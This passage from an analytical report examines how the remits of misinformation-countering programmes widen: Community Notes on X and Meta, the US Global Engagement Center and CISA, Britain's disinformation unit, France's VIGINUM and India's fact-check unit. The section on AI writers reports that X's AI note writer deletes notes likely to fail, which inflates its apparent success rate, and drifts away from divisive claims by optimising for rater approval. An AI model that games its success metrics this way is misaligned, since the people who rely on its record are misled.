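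The software adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. X shows a note publicly if its intercept is at least 0.40 and marks it unhelpful if the intercept is −0.08 or below. It labels notes in between "needs more ratings".

In a simplified example, the general mean is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and each rater's past ratings place them at either +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

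| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 who find it helpful | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| Raters at −1 who find it helpful | 0 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
| Note factor $f_n$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept $i_n$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Shown |

For Note A, the predictions must be 1 for one side and 0 for the other, so 0.4 + $i_n$ + $f_n$ = 1 and 0.4 + $i_n$ − $f_n$ = 0. This gives an intercept of 0.1, well short of the threshold. For Note B, both sides average 0.9, so the viewpoint term $f_n$ is 0 and the intercept is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Although the notes are equally popular, Note B has a higher intercept because it has support from both sides.

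The real program also penalises large values (regularisation). It penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it tends to attribute approval to shared viewpoint where it can. The penalty would not change either result in the example. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes the resulting score as the average rating after removing leniency and viewpoint, shrunk slightly towards zero. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists further safeguards on X, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together and waiting for more ratings before confirming a note's status.

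The formula seems to work as intended on real data. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted a version of it to 1.57 million notes and found that the intercept separated published notes from rejected ones, while the viewpoint factor alone did no better than chance.

The algorithm derives its viewpoint scale entirely from past ratings, so the scale has no preset meaning. An expert consulted for the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* pointed out that in some countries it might separate people who like a particular football star from people who dislike the player. A note could then "bridge" that divide while the algorithm failed to measure the country's main political conflict. The Board also worried that two rival majorities could agree on a note because both were prejudiced against the same minority.

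A high score also measures agreement among raters, not truth. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the false claim that officials were rigging the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and both people and AI writers proposed notes on it, but none were rated highly enough to pass.

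Organised groups can exploit the need for agreement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that a conspiracy channel on Telegram with more than 160,000 subscribers asked its subscribers to vote down a note on one of its claims about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had been rated helpful within about three hours but lost that status after about a day.

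A system like this has little room to drift into new subjects, because contributors can already annotate almost any post. Instead, the need for agreement across viewpoints and the mildness of annotation restrain the system.

### Speed, coverage and effect

Notes do seem to work once they appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who are part of the team that runs the programme, summarise the research in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate.

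Many notes arrive late, though. The Oversight Board cites one analysis in which notes on X appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, and another in which the average delay was 26 hours. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 took a median of about six hours to reach a verdict. The lower figure doesn't prove the system has become much faster, because a few very slow notes can raise an average without affecting the median, and R Street timed only notes that reached a verdict.

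Coverage is the bigger weakness. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of all notes were stuck at "needs more ratings" in October 2026, a share that had barely moved in three years. A note needs about ten ratings to have a chance of being shown, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the stuck notes had fewer. More raters might help some of those get shown. The other 46% had enough ratings, but their raters had not reached agreement, so adding raters would probably help them less.

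The system is weakest in a crisis. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of 1,060 posts by five prominent accounts that spread false claims during the riots after the 2024 Southport killings. The analysis found a note on only one of the posts. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* quotes the British think tank Demos, which concluded that notes failed to mitigate the false information behind the unrest.

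### AI writers on X

X has tried to solve the shortage of notes with AI. Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to connect AI writers to the system, though people still do all the rating. A new AI writer first drafts 50 trial notes, and software checks that they have working links, aren't abusive, and address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, the number of notes it may submit depends on its hit rate, which is helpful notes minus unhelpful ones as a share of all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

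R Street found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes in its sample and 8.9% of human ones. Such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers treat deleted notes. X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, monitors early ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. DiResta included the deleted notes and found that only about 9% of X's AI notes succeeded, roughly the same as for other leading AI writers and worse than for some of the most prolific human writers.

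Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown in June 2026. By September its six accounts were writing 55% of the notes shown. DiResta says it had not previously been clear that X ran these accounts, and she argues that X has taken back much of the power it had given users.

Miller and colleagues reply that users still decide which notes appear, and they describe AI writing as an addition to human work. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. But if X's accounts write 55% of that total, the number from everyone else has fallen by roughly a sixth. AI may have discouraged volunteers, or they may have been leaving anyway. The Oversight Board cites research showing that the share of authors who stay active was already falling.

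Raters can judge only the notes that writers submit. On 42% of the posts with a published note in June, only AI writers had proposed notes, so they alone decided what raters could consider. X trains its writer on past ratings and filters out drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. This saves volunteers' time, but it probably also steers the writer away from claims that divide people, including some that badly need correcting. The rule for showing a note did not change, so this drift comes from delegating the writing to AI. Outsiders could at least detect it, because X publishes its ratings data and the writer's code.

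### Meta's version and the Oversight Board

Meta built its own version of Community Notes on X's algorithm when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States. Contributors have a wider mandate because they can annotate opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers could not, but a note doesn't reduce a post's reach or count against its author. As of the Board's opinion in March 2026, authors also could not appeal against notes, which would be unacceptable on the procedural view.

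Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under fact-checking, but they are mostly different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% of the equivalent posts on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer and needed time.

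Before the 2026 midterm elections, Meta was publishing about 240 Community Notes a day. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the final month and classed about a quarter as political. Some corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context. Meta had told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, but in November it was still publishing only a page of about 40 recent notes. Outsiders cannot see which notes Meta's raters rejected, so they have little chance of spotting drift in the programme.

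Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes abroad. The Board advised leaving out countries with a history of large-scale coordinated disinformation, crises or long conflicts, or persistent obstacles to internet access. It said Meta should not introduce notes in repressive states until it could show that it protected contributors' identities. It also urged caution around elections and in societies whose divisions don't fit on a single scale. It advised Meta to give more weight to the risk that notes might cause harm than to the risk that they might fail to prevent it. The Board also warned that AI note writers might crowd out minority views, and Meta said it had no plans to allow AI writers.

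The opinion "neither endorses nor opposes" the expansion, and VOX-Pol stresses that the Board made no recommendation on whether the expansion was legitimate or wise. This resembles the objection that procedure can legitimise a bad mandate, because Meta chose the question and the Board answered only that question. An article in Just Security argues, more favourably, that the Board can serve as a real check on a platform's power.

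How much the Board's advice constrains Meta depends on what Meta does with it. The Board asked to see Meta's criteria every six months, with evidence of how the company applied them to each country. Meta agreed only in part in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026). It said it intended to keep the Board updated and would discuss the format of the reports, but it did not commit to a six-month schedule. In September 2026 it announced that it would extend notes to sixteen Latin American countries.

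## How United States agencies' remits widened

Critics say several US agencies exceeded their remits, and defenders say the agencies had approval for what they did. For the Global Engagement Center, the founding texts settle much of this dispute. Congress approved its largest expansion, but some of the Center's dealings with Americans' speech lacked clear authority. CISA is harder to judge because Congress never explicitly told it to counter false claims. Its officials inferred that job from their duty to protect critical infrastructure, then interpreted the duty more and more broadly.

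### From terrorist messaging to foreign propaganda

President Obama ordered the creation of the Global Engagement Center in March 2016. It replaced a State Department office that had worked under three names since 2006. The order, quoted in State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022), covered communications that were "directed at foreign audiences abroad" and intended to weaken international terrorist organisations.

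In December 2016 Congress authorised a much broader mandate for the Center in the annual defence act. The Center now had to "recognize, understand, expose, and counter" propaganda and disinformation from foreign states and other foreign groups that aimed to undermine US national security interests. This extended its mandate from terrorist groups to any hostile foreign source. Because a claim no longer needed any link to terrorism, the mandate also covered more subjects and set a lower threshold for harm.

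The act also defined the Center's remit differently. The order specified whom the Center should address, while the main clause of the act specified where the propaganda came from. Suppose a Russian state outlet invents a story about American soldiers and a website in Ohio repeats it. The website was outside the Center's remit under the order, but under the act staff could reasonably study how the story spread, which meant looking at what an American publisher had written.

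According to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center* (2024), a 2018 amendment required the Center to "lead" and "direct" the government's work in this field as well as coordinate it. The amendment did not add new speakers or subjects to the Center's remit.

The Center's mandate required it to lead, but it never managed to. The 2022 inspection found that it mostly supported other agencies, several of which had started their own programmes, some with far more money than the Center.

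The inspectors were more worried about how much the Center delegated to contractors, who made up 117 of its 167 staff. The division that collected social media data consisted of 43 contractors, and the official who supervised them also oversaw six other divisions. Staff told the inspectors that contractors were deciding to publish reports without approval from a government employee. Most of the Center's evaluations also focused on counterterrorism, which accounted for only two of its ten strategic objectives, so it did little to evaluate the work that Congress had added in 2016.

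### What the Center's money paid for

At the time of the inspection, the Center managed 17 grants and similar awards worth about $47 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that plaintiffs in several lawsuits accused groups the Center funded of getting Americans' posts removed or restricted, sometimes through work unrelated to the grants.

The most detailed evidence concerns a software test that involved NewsGuard. It comes from documents in the lawsuit by The Federalist and The Daily Wire. Their lead counsel, Margot Cleveland, describes these documents in The Federalist's *Government-Funded Censor Told State Dept. Its Testing Wouldn’t Focus On U.S. Audiences*. A litigant chose what to quote, but the quotations are specific.

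Under the plan, a company called PeakMetrics would find popular and divisive stories about the US elections. Another, Omelas, would look for evidence that foreign states were behind them. The two would then assess which stories had entered domestic discussion, and NewsGuard would report on the reliability of the sites where the stories kept appearing.

In September 2020 somebody at the State Department questioned this. The reply was that the test would "NOT focus on US audiences", and that staff had not sought legal advice for that reason. An official then cleared the test, but asked how anyone could tell whether a story had entered domestic messaging without analysing it. Cleveland found no answer in the emails. The test ran from 14 December 2020 to 7 January 2021, and PeakMetrics's report used Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, and The Blaze, an outlet based in Texas, as examples.

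Cleveland says that the test targeted The Blaze, but by her account it produced a preliminary analysis and a dashboard mock-up, and she doesn't describe The Blaze losing any advertising or readers because of it. The better criticism is that staff knew where the legal boundary was, designed a test that was almost certain to cross it, and skipped the legal review.

The Center paid for the test and the platform that hosted it, through a grant of more than $2 million to a firm called Park Advisors. So public money helped companies improve tools they could also use on American outlets. In May 2021, one official warned that the arrangement could look like a subsidy for private research, but a colleague dismissed this as a low risk.

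Cleveland's account does not show that the Center paid for NewsGuard's low ratings of The Federalist and The Daily Wire, so DiResta's claim that such ratings were a separate line of business stands. But her description of the grants as work on foreign disinformation doesn't fully fit a test that looked at American coverage of an American election. Cleveland's article does not cover the grant to the Global Disinformation Index, so it doesn't show whether that money supported the Index's list of risky US news sites.

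The test and the "sloppy lists" that DiResta concedes are fairly good evidence that the Center, without authorisation, extended its work from foreign propagandists to Americans who repeated or resembled them. Nobody has shown how large this shift was. The Center's actions also changed, from sending its own messages abroad to funding analysis and giving platforms the names of accounts. The 2016 act's words "expose, and counter" probably cover those actions when the target is foreign.

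### The Center's expiry date

Under the 2016 act, the Center was to close eight years after enactment, on 23 December 2024. In 2024 some members of Congress proposed extending its term to 2031. To meet the critics' objections, their proposals would have required the Secretary of State to certify that no grant would pay for partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship of Americans. Congress left these proposals out of the final defence bill. A funding bill of 17 December included a one-year extension, but the House took no further action on that bill, and the bill Congress passed four days later did not include the extension.

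An expiry date makes an agency much easier to close. Because the Center had one, its opponents only had to block an extension instead of passing a law.

The Center's legal authority ended on that date, but its staff kept working until Rubio closed the successor office. During that time they had no statute defining their task. They could probably rely on the State Department's general powers, but it would have been hard to say what exceeded their remit.

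### CISA and the meaning of critical infrastructure

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018 to protect critical infrastructure, such as communications networks, from physical attacks and hacking. The government had already classed election systems as critical infrastructure in response to Russian interference in 2016. Officials reasoned that false claims about voting, like hacking, could damage elections. In 2018 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kirstjen Nielsen, set up a Countering Foreign Influence Task Force to deal with disinformation about election infrastructure.

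CISA's work later changed in all five dimensions, although its actions eventually became milder.

| Dimension | Starting point in 2018 | Later practice | Authority for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Foreign influence operations | Domestic sources as well | Officials' decision |
| Subject | Elections | COVID-19, vaccines and 5G | Officials' reading of "critical infrastructure" |
| Harm threshold | Threats to election infrastructure | "General" misinformation, disinformation and malinformation | Officials' decision |
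| Action | Notices to platforms about voting claims | Public education; no notices in the 2022 election cycle | None needed to do less |
| Delegation | Government staff | Informal cooperation with outside researchers | Approval by government lawyers, according to the researchers |

Much of this comes from *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns*, a 2022 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. In January 2021, CISA turned the task force into a team for misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, with 15 full- and part-time staff and the stated aim of "more flexibility". A CISA official told the auditors that the team countered all types of disinformation "to be responsive to current events", a description that leaves the mandate with hardly any fixed subject.

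Some of the new subjects suited CISA better than others. The Intercept's *Truth Cops* (2022) mentions intelligence reports that linked the threat of attacks on mobile phone masts to people who believed 5G spread COVID-19. Correcting that belief could protect actual infrastructure. Vaccine hesitancy is a weaker fit. Officials could argue that health care is critical infrastructure too, but that argument would cover almost any false medical claim. In November 2021, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, went further and said that the most critical infrastructure was "our cognitive infrastructure", a reading that would extend CISA's remit to anything people believe.

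Others wanted CISA or its parent department to go further. In June 2022 CISA's outside advisers drafted a report urging it to address false information that undermined the courts, the financial system or public health measures. The Intercept also obtained a draft Homeland Security strategy that listed racial justice, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and US support for Ukraine as subjects of "inaccurate information". These drafts don't show that CISA flagged posts on any of those subjects.

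CISA mostly took mild actions on the newer subjects. The audit describes its work on the pandemic and 5G as toolkits and web pages for the public, while the notices to platforms that the audit describes were about voting. The audit contains no sign that CISA reported people who doubted the vaccines to Facebook.

Homeland Security's published strategies do not explain the move to domestic sources. According to the audit, the 2019 and 2020 strategies focused on foreign actors, including those who might exploit the pandemic. An internal memo from June 2020 did discuss disinformation by domestic extremists, but only where they used it to incite violence.

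Officials told the auditors that CISA could counter disinformation only if it threatened critical infrastructure or cybersecurity. CISA's staff stretched this limit by reinterpreting an existing rule, which Galvin and Hacker call conversion. The vaccine material is the most likely to have exceeded the limit, but no court or legislature had said how far "critical infrastructure" extended to beliefs about it, and the auditors did not accuse CISA of overreach. They criticised the department for having no unified strategy and warned that its agencies' separate legal limits kept them from addressing "the full range" of threats, criticism that can encourage a mandate to grow.

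### How CISA forwarded reports to platforms

State or local election officials usually found the posts that CISA sent to platforms. They reported each post either to CISA or to a reporting service run by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, and the report then went to the platform. CISA's emails carried a disclaimer that the agency "neither has nor seeks the ability to remove ..." posts, and that it would not reward or punish a platform for its decision.

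Other records use firmer language. The Intercept quotes meeting notes from before the 2020 election that include a call for platforms to give "timely responses, to include the removal of reported misinformation from the platform where possible". The disclaimer is relevant to whether CISA coerced anybody, but not to whether the posts fell within its remit.

The reports varied widely in quality. One email chain that Homeland Security forwarded to Twitter concerned an account with 56 followers, whose profile said it was a parody and asked for the locations of cannabis shops. A state official on the thread wasn't sure Twitter could do anything about it, and Twitter promised to "escalate" the matter. Few people would object to a government passing on another report, in which the Center for Internet Security flagged an email to Arizona voters that impersonated a federal election agency and linked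 to a fake voting website asking for their Social Security numbers.

The parody account is also evidence that Homeland Security had begun to cover a wider range of speakers before the 2021 reorganisation made this official. In 2020 the task force still had "foreign influence" in its name, but the department was already forwarding complaints about accounts with no apparent foreign connection.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

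The Election Integrity Partnership's *EIP Final Report* says that no US agency had an explicit mandate to monitor and correct election misinformation, especially when it came from within the United States. The Partnership grew out of this gap, and the idea came from four students on Stanford-funded internships at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its organisers presented the plan to CISA on 9 July 2020 and formally launched the Partnership later that month, 100 days before the election.

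The Partnership had about 120 analysts. They looked for posts that misled people about voting procedures, deterred them from voting, encouraged fraud or cast doubt on the results without evidence. They excluded claims about candidates' character or actions. For each suspected case, an analyst opened a ticket and researched the claim. If a post seemed to break a platform's rules, the Partnership added that platform to the ticket. In October 2020, for example, many Facebook users were copying a well-meant message about marks on ballots, although its advice did not apply in every state. An analyst alerted Facebook and Twitter.

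The final report counts 639 tickets within the project's scope, containing 4,832 links. When the researchers checked the links in December 2020, platforms had labelled 21% of them and hidden 1% behind a warning. Another 13%, or roughly 630 links, had disappeared, but users may have deleted some of those posts themselves. The remaining 65% showed no sign of action. The researchers could not tell whether platforms had quietly shown a post to fewer people, so the true share of restricted posts may be higher than 35%.

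Other figures in the report support the critics' case. Fewer than 1% of the tickets had an element of foreign interference, so the Partnership was overwhelmingly examining what Americans said to each other. Analysts also found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of the tickets. Some of the other claims had attracted too little attention for fact-checkers to cover, and some were hard for anyone to verify. However, analysts brought in an outside organisation on 363 of the 639 tickets, so opening a ticket did not always mean reporting a post.

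CISA's responsibility for any of this depends on how closely it worked with the Election Integrity Partnership. In a later statement, the Partnership said that CISA had sent it no examples of misinformation, that it had sent platforms nothing on CISA's behalf, and that lawyers in the first Trump administration had approved the relationship. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *Partnership targeted election misinformation, not conservatives*, Cercone (2022) also found that CISA had sent the Partnership no examples and that the Partnership had sent platforms no reports on CISA's behalf.

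CISA was still indirectly linked to the Partnership. When election officials used the Center for Internet Security's reporting service, their reports also went into the Partnership's ticket system, and the final report says that CISA's task force helped with the reporting process. The Center for Internet Security filed 101 of the tickets, or 16%, while the Partnership's own staff found 79%. CISA did not run the Partnership, but it was consulted on and cooperated with a private project doing work that no agency had a clear mandate to do. This was informal delegation, without a contract that could have set limits. A remark by Geoff Hale, who led CISA's election security work, adds to the suspicion. According to The Intercept, he recommended using outside non-profits as a clearing house for information "to avoid the appearance of government propaganda".

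In a June 2023 report, Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee accused CISA of turning to domestic censorship and using outside groups to help. CISA replied that it had never censored speech or facilitated censorship. The records support the narrower charge that CISA passed on complaints about Americans' posts under a mandate that did not clearly cover them. The platforms took no action on most of the links the Partnership reported.

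CISA stopped working with social media companies on disinformation after the 2022 election, according to a later audit quoted in CyberScoop's *OIG audit calls for more clarity from CISA, DHS on disinformation mission*. A spokesperson said that CISA had not forwarded any posts during that election cycle. CISA did not tell the auditors why it stopped. It may have been reacting to the lawsuit that Missouri and Louisiana filed in May 2022, but no judge had yet ruled against the agency.

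CISA resumed contact with platforms in 2024 but did not try to influence their moderation decisions. That September, GAO described CISA's remaining work as educating the public about disinformation and giving election officials materials to share. Homeland Security put CISA's foreign-influence staff on leave a few months later.

### Two smaller bodies

The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinates intelligence analysis of foreign governments' influence operations, had a firmer legal basis than CISA's team. Congress provided for it in a 2019 statute, and it opened in 2022. The statute already covered foreign attempts to sway American public opinion, so the Center could study operations aimed at Americans without widening its remit.

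The Department of Homeland Security announced the Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 and formally abolished it that August, so the Board's remit had little time to widen. Its stated focus was falsehoods spread by foreign states, criminal organisations and people smugglers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Disinformation Governance Board*. Jankowicz said the Board had no operational authority, but it would have had some influence over funding. Grassley and Hawley (2022), two Republican senators who had seen internal documents, wrote that the department's agencies had to coordinate funding proposals for work on disinformation with the Board before submitting them.

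The work that the Board was supposed to guide carried on. Some of it was uncontroversial, such as protecting hurricane survivors from scams (DHS, 2022). But Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas told senators that the department had been countering disinformation for nearly ten years, and that he found it "quite disconcerting" that no guardrails had guided the work. The same year, his department assured its inspector general that lawyers, privacy officials and civil rights officials were ensuring the work followed "appropriate safeguards". Both statements can be true if those officials reviewed individual projects without a common written standard. In that case, nobody had specified in advance which speakers and subjects were off limits, and an auditor would have had little basis for judging whether the work had drifted.

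## How units in Britain, France and India were widened or held back

Britain, France and India each set up, or tried to set up, a unit to deal with false claims, and each defined the unit's limits differently. British ministers describe their unit's remit in answers to Parliament and can change it without a vote. A French decree lists four conditions that a case must meet. India's government wrote a rule that let its own unit judge claims about the government, but the courts blocked it before the unit could use it. Three countries are too few to prove much, but comparing them gives some idea of whether a mandate's wording affects how much it widens.

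### Britain's unit during the pandemic

According to the encyclopedia article *Counter disinformation unit*, Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit dates from 2019 and commissioned reports from Logically, an artificial intelligence firm. The unit belonged to the culture department (DCMS) until 2023, when it began moving to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the DCMS privacy notice *Counter-Disinformation Unit* (2023).

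*Britain's expanding censorship machine* (Attenborough, 2025), an article for the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, says that the unit began by monitoring foreign influence campaigns and took on lawful domestic speech during the pandemic, including criticism of lockdowns. If so, the unit widened both whose speech it monitored and which subjects it covered. But no act of Parliament set up the unit, so its later work can't be compared with a founding statute.

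The best evidence about the pandemic work comes from subject access requests, which let people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) says the replies showed that government units collected lawful and accurate posts by MPs, academics, journalists and campaigners, and circulated them in "disinformation reports". Attenborough gives the example of David Davis, a Conservative MP who questioned the mathematics behind Imperial College's pandemic model. The unit's files described him as "critical of the Government".

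In February 2024, a minister told the House of Lords that the unit had never gone after individuals. He said it looked for large-scale attempts to manipulate information, generally by foreign states, according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Combating Disinformation*. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officials who search for posts about lockdown modelling will collect critics' names without setting out to follow anyone. Still, the entry on Davis, as Attenborough quotes it, records a political position rather than a falsehood, which supports the charge that officials collected domestic criticism. The entry doesn't show that they asked a platform to act against Davis, and Attenborough doesn't say that they did.

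The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened a case after The Telegraph reported on the monitoring in June 2023. It closed the case two months later with a short letter based on information from DSIT (ICO, 2023). According to the letter, the unit studied "narratives" that could threaten public health, public safety or national security, ministers agreed these areas, and a contractor helped with the analysis. The letter also lists safeguards such as a privacy notice and a usual two-year limit on keeping personal data.

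This review was much narrower than the critics wanted. The ICO considered how the unit handled personal data, but never decided whether the unit should have been collecting an MP's criticism at all. A later disclosure by the ICO shows that its staff had written a paper during the pandemic recommending that the ICO look for ways to support the government's COVID-19 messaging and the Counter Disinformation Cell, a wider group that the unit fed into.

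### A new name and several remits

In October 2023 the unit became the National Security Online Information Team. Ministers said the new name reflected a revised remit, but they have described that remit in different ways. In March 2024 one told MPs that the team tackled the greatest national security risks, specifically foreign states, threats to elections, and AI and deepfakes (answer quoted in Powerbase, *Counter Disinformation Unit*). A month later the team's privacy notice added public safety (DSIT, *National Security Online Information Team*, 2024). By September 2025 the minister responsible was describing the remit as information threats to British audiences, with a focus on public safety or national security (Narayan, *National Security Online Information Team*, 2025). That answer does not mention foreign states.

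The following month, an MP asked what the team's statutory basis was. Narayan (2025) named none, and replied that ministers kept the remit under review and answered to Parliament for it. The Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee had already called for an independent review of the unit in its April 2024 report *Trusted voices*, and the government responded that November (House of Lords Library, 2026). Narayan's reply came nearly a year after that response and mentioned only the ministers' own review.

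The team has an internal policy, which Big Brother Watch obtained and published. Staff may look only at public posts, must search for content rather than follow particular people, and need ministers' agreement for sustained monitoring of a subject. They may not flag posts by journalists, political parties or elected officials, but members of the public don't get the same protection. Big Brother Watch also says staff must flag a post if they consider it harmful, if it breaks a platform's terms, or if it represents an emerging threat. If so, staff could report a post that breaks no platform rule.

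The policy also tells staff to keep less personal data. This improves privacy but makes subject access requests less useful, and outsiders learned about the pandemic work through those requests.

### What the riot emails show

In 2025 the US House Judiciary Committee released emails that the team had sent to platforms during the riots of August 2024. Attenborough quotes several of them. On 3 August officials told TikTok about "significant volumes of anti-immigrant content" and about claims that the police treated different groups unequally. They asked what TikTok was seeing and what it had done in response.

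The next day officials asked TikTok to assess a video of someone scrolling through a freedom of information request about hotels for asylum seekers, and mentioned "a definite sense of urgency". Attenborough takes this to mean that officials saw requesting public information as inflammatory. They were probably more concerned that the request called asylum seekers "undocumented fighting age males", which they pointed out in the email. In another exchange, officials' example of "misleading or dangerous narratives" was a video of men waving Pakistani flags in Manchester, with a caption saying that the place looked like Islamabad.

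Government sources replied that the team's job was to check whether companies were dealing with harmful content, and that platforms made their own decisions. None of the emails Attenborough quotes contains an order to remove a post, and he does not report that any of these posts came down, so his description of the emails as efforts to "suppress" criticism is an interpretation. But a government department writing urgently during a riot is harder to ignore than an ordinary user.

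Whether the emails show drift depends on which version of the remit applies. Riots are clearly a matter of public safety, so the emails fit the wording of the notice the team published in April 2024. But the team had probably gone beyond what the minister told the Lords that February, because nothing in the quoted emails connects the TikTok video to a foreign state or a large-scale operation.

The number of flags may have fallen even though the remit stayed broad. Big Brother Watch claims they fell by 95% after it published its investigation in 2023, but its announcement doesn't give the underlying figures, and the group has an interest in crediting its own campaign. ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) gives firmer numbers. DSIT made 180 referrals to platforms in 2024, an average of 15 a month. It made ten in June, during the general election campaign, and disclosed that figure only after the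 person who requested it complained to the ICO. DSIT had already deleted all but one of a contractor's election reports from the week in question, under its retention policy.

In March 2026 the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee recommended creating a National Counter Disinformation Centre similar to the French and Swedish bodies. The House of Lords Library reports that the government promised in June to take the idea into account.

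### The four conditions in France's decree

VIGINUM is a French technical service that detects foreign interference in online debate. The government created it in 2021 within the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister. Nicolas Roche, who heads the secretariat, explained VIGINUM's remit to a parliamentary committee in March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 40*, 2026). To fall within that remit, a case must meet all four conditions in the decree.

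In a hypothetical case, a retired bus driver in Limoges writes on Facebook shortly before a local election that the mayor has secretly sold the public swimming pool to a developer. The claim is false, and 900 residents share it.

| Condition | What it requires | The rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign actor | A foreign state, group or person takes part | Fails, because everyone involved lives in Limoges |
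| Content | The material is plainly inaccurate or misleading | Passes, because the mayor has sold nothing |
| Amplification | Somebody spreads it deliberately, artificially and on a massive scale | Fails, because residents shared it from their own accounts |
| Gravity | It could harm the fundamental interests of the nation, as French law defines them | Fails, because a dispute over one pool does not reach that level |

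Any one of these failures would put the rumour outside VIGINUM's remit. If a network of fake accounts run from Russia copied the rumour and spread similar ones about hundreds of towns to discredit the elections, VIGINUM could investigate the network. The bus driver would still be a French citizen who had made a mistake.

Roche considers amplification and gravity the essential conditions and content a minor one. He also says that VIGINUM is not a "ministry of truth" and does not rule on what is true. That slightly overstates the case, since somebody has to decide whether the material is plainly inaccurate or misleading, but falsehood alone is never enough to bring a post within VIGINUM's remit.

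The French decree's amplification condition probably does most to protect ordinary speakers, because a person who sincerely repeats a Russian story is not amplifying it artificially. The Global Engagement Center in the United States was also limited to countering foreign propaganda, yet its lists of suspected propagandists included real Americans.

Gravity is the easiest condition to stretch. Roche listed interference from Russia, China and Iran, but also from non-state actors in the American MAGA movement and operators who only want advertising income. A foreign business that stirs up arguments for clicks easily meets the foreign condition. Whether it threatens the nation's fundamental interests is a matter of judgement, so a service that wanted more work could find such threats more often.

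### VIGINUM's cases and its wider access to data

VIGINUM often has to examine an operation before it can tell where the operation came from. In *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !*, Beaune and Loiseau (2026) count 259 manipulative campaigns that VIGINUM has identified since 2021. It linked 174 of them to foreign interference, which leaves 85, about a third, without an established foreign link. The figures may stop at the end of 2024, because the article refers to VIGINUM's activity report for that year. They show that VIGINUM's analysts look at a good deal of material that may turn out to be domestic, though they don't show that it targeted French speakers.

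Before the municipal elections of March 2026, VIGINUM detected four foreign operations. In *Rapport d'information sur le bouclier européen de la démocratie*, a report for the French Senate, Marie and Morin-Desailly (2026) say that two of the operations used methods associated with pro-Russian groups. Roche, whose service exists to find such threats, told the committee that all four had very little visibility or impact.

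One later finding fits VIGINUM's remit less well. The House of Lords Library describes the service's main task as detecting foreign interference in French public debate, but in June 2026 VIGINUM accused an Israeli firm, BlackCore, of interfering before the Scottish parliamentary elections. It published its report on the French elections the same day, so the Scottish finding may have been a by-product of that work. Regularly monitoring other countries' elections would be drift in subject.

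The government has openly widened VIGINUM's access to data. Under the 2021 rules, the service could collect public data only from platforms with at least five million users. Roche said that many operations begin on smaller platforms, so a decree in February 2026 removed this threshold and let VIGINUM keep data for longer. The four conditions stayed the same. France's data protection authority and its Council of State, which advises the government on draft decrees, both gave favourable opinions on the decree before the government adopted it.

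The decree authorised VIGINUM to watch more places but did not change which speakers or subjects it may pursue. One drawback is that analysts will probably collect more posts by ordinary French users while looking for foreign ones. In return, the decree strengthened the ethics and scientific committee that oversees the service and added to its duty of transparency. VIGINUM may use only openly available information.

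A 2018 French law lets a civil judge act urgently against false information before national elections, and Roche suggested that the government might ask Parliament to extend it to local elections. Beaune and Loiseau want an election task force, modelled on Canada's, that would bring together intelligence services and civilian authorities and could warn the public about interference. Both ideas were still proposals in spring 2026, and neither would change VIGINUM's four conditions. Of all these changes, only the February decree is known to be in force.

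### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023, India's government amended its rules for online platforms to give itself a much broader power over a narrower subject. *Editors Guild of India versus Union of India & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2024) quotes the new wording, which required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about "any business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that failed to comply would lose their safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what their users post.

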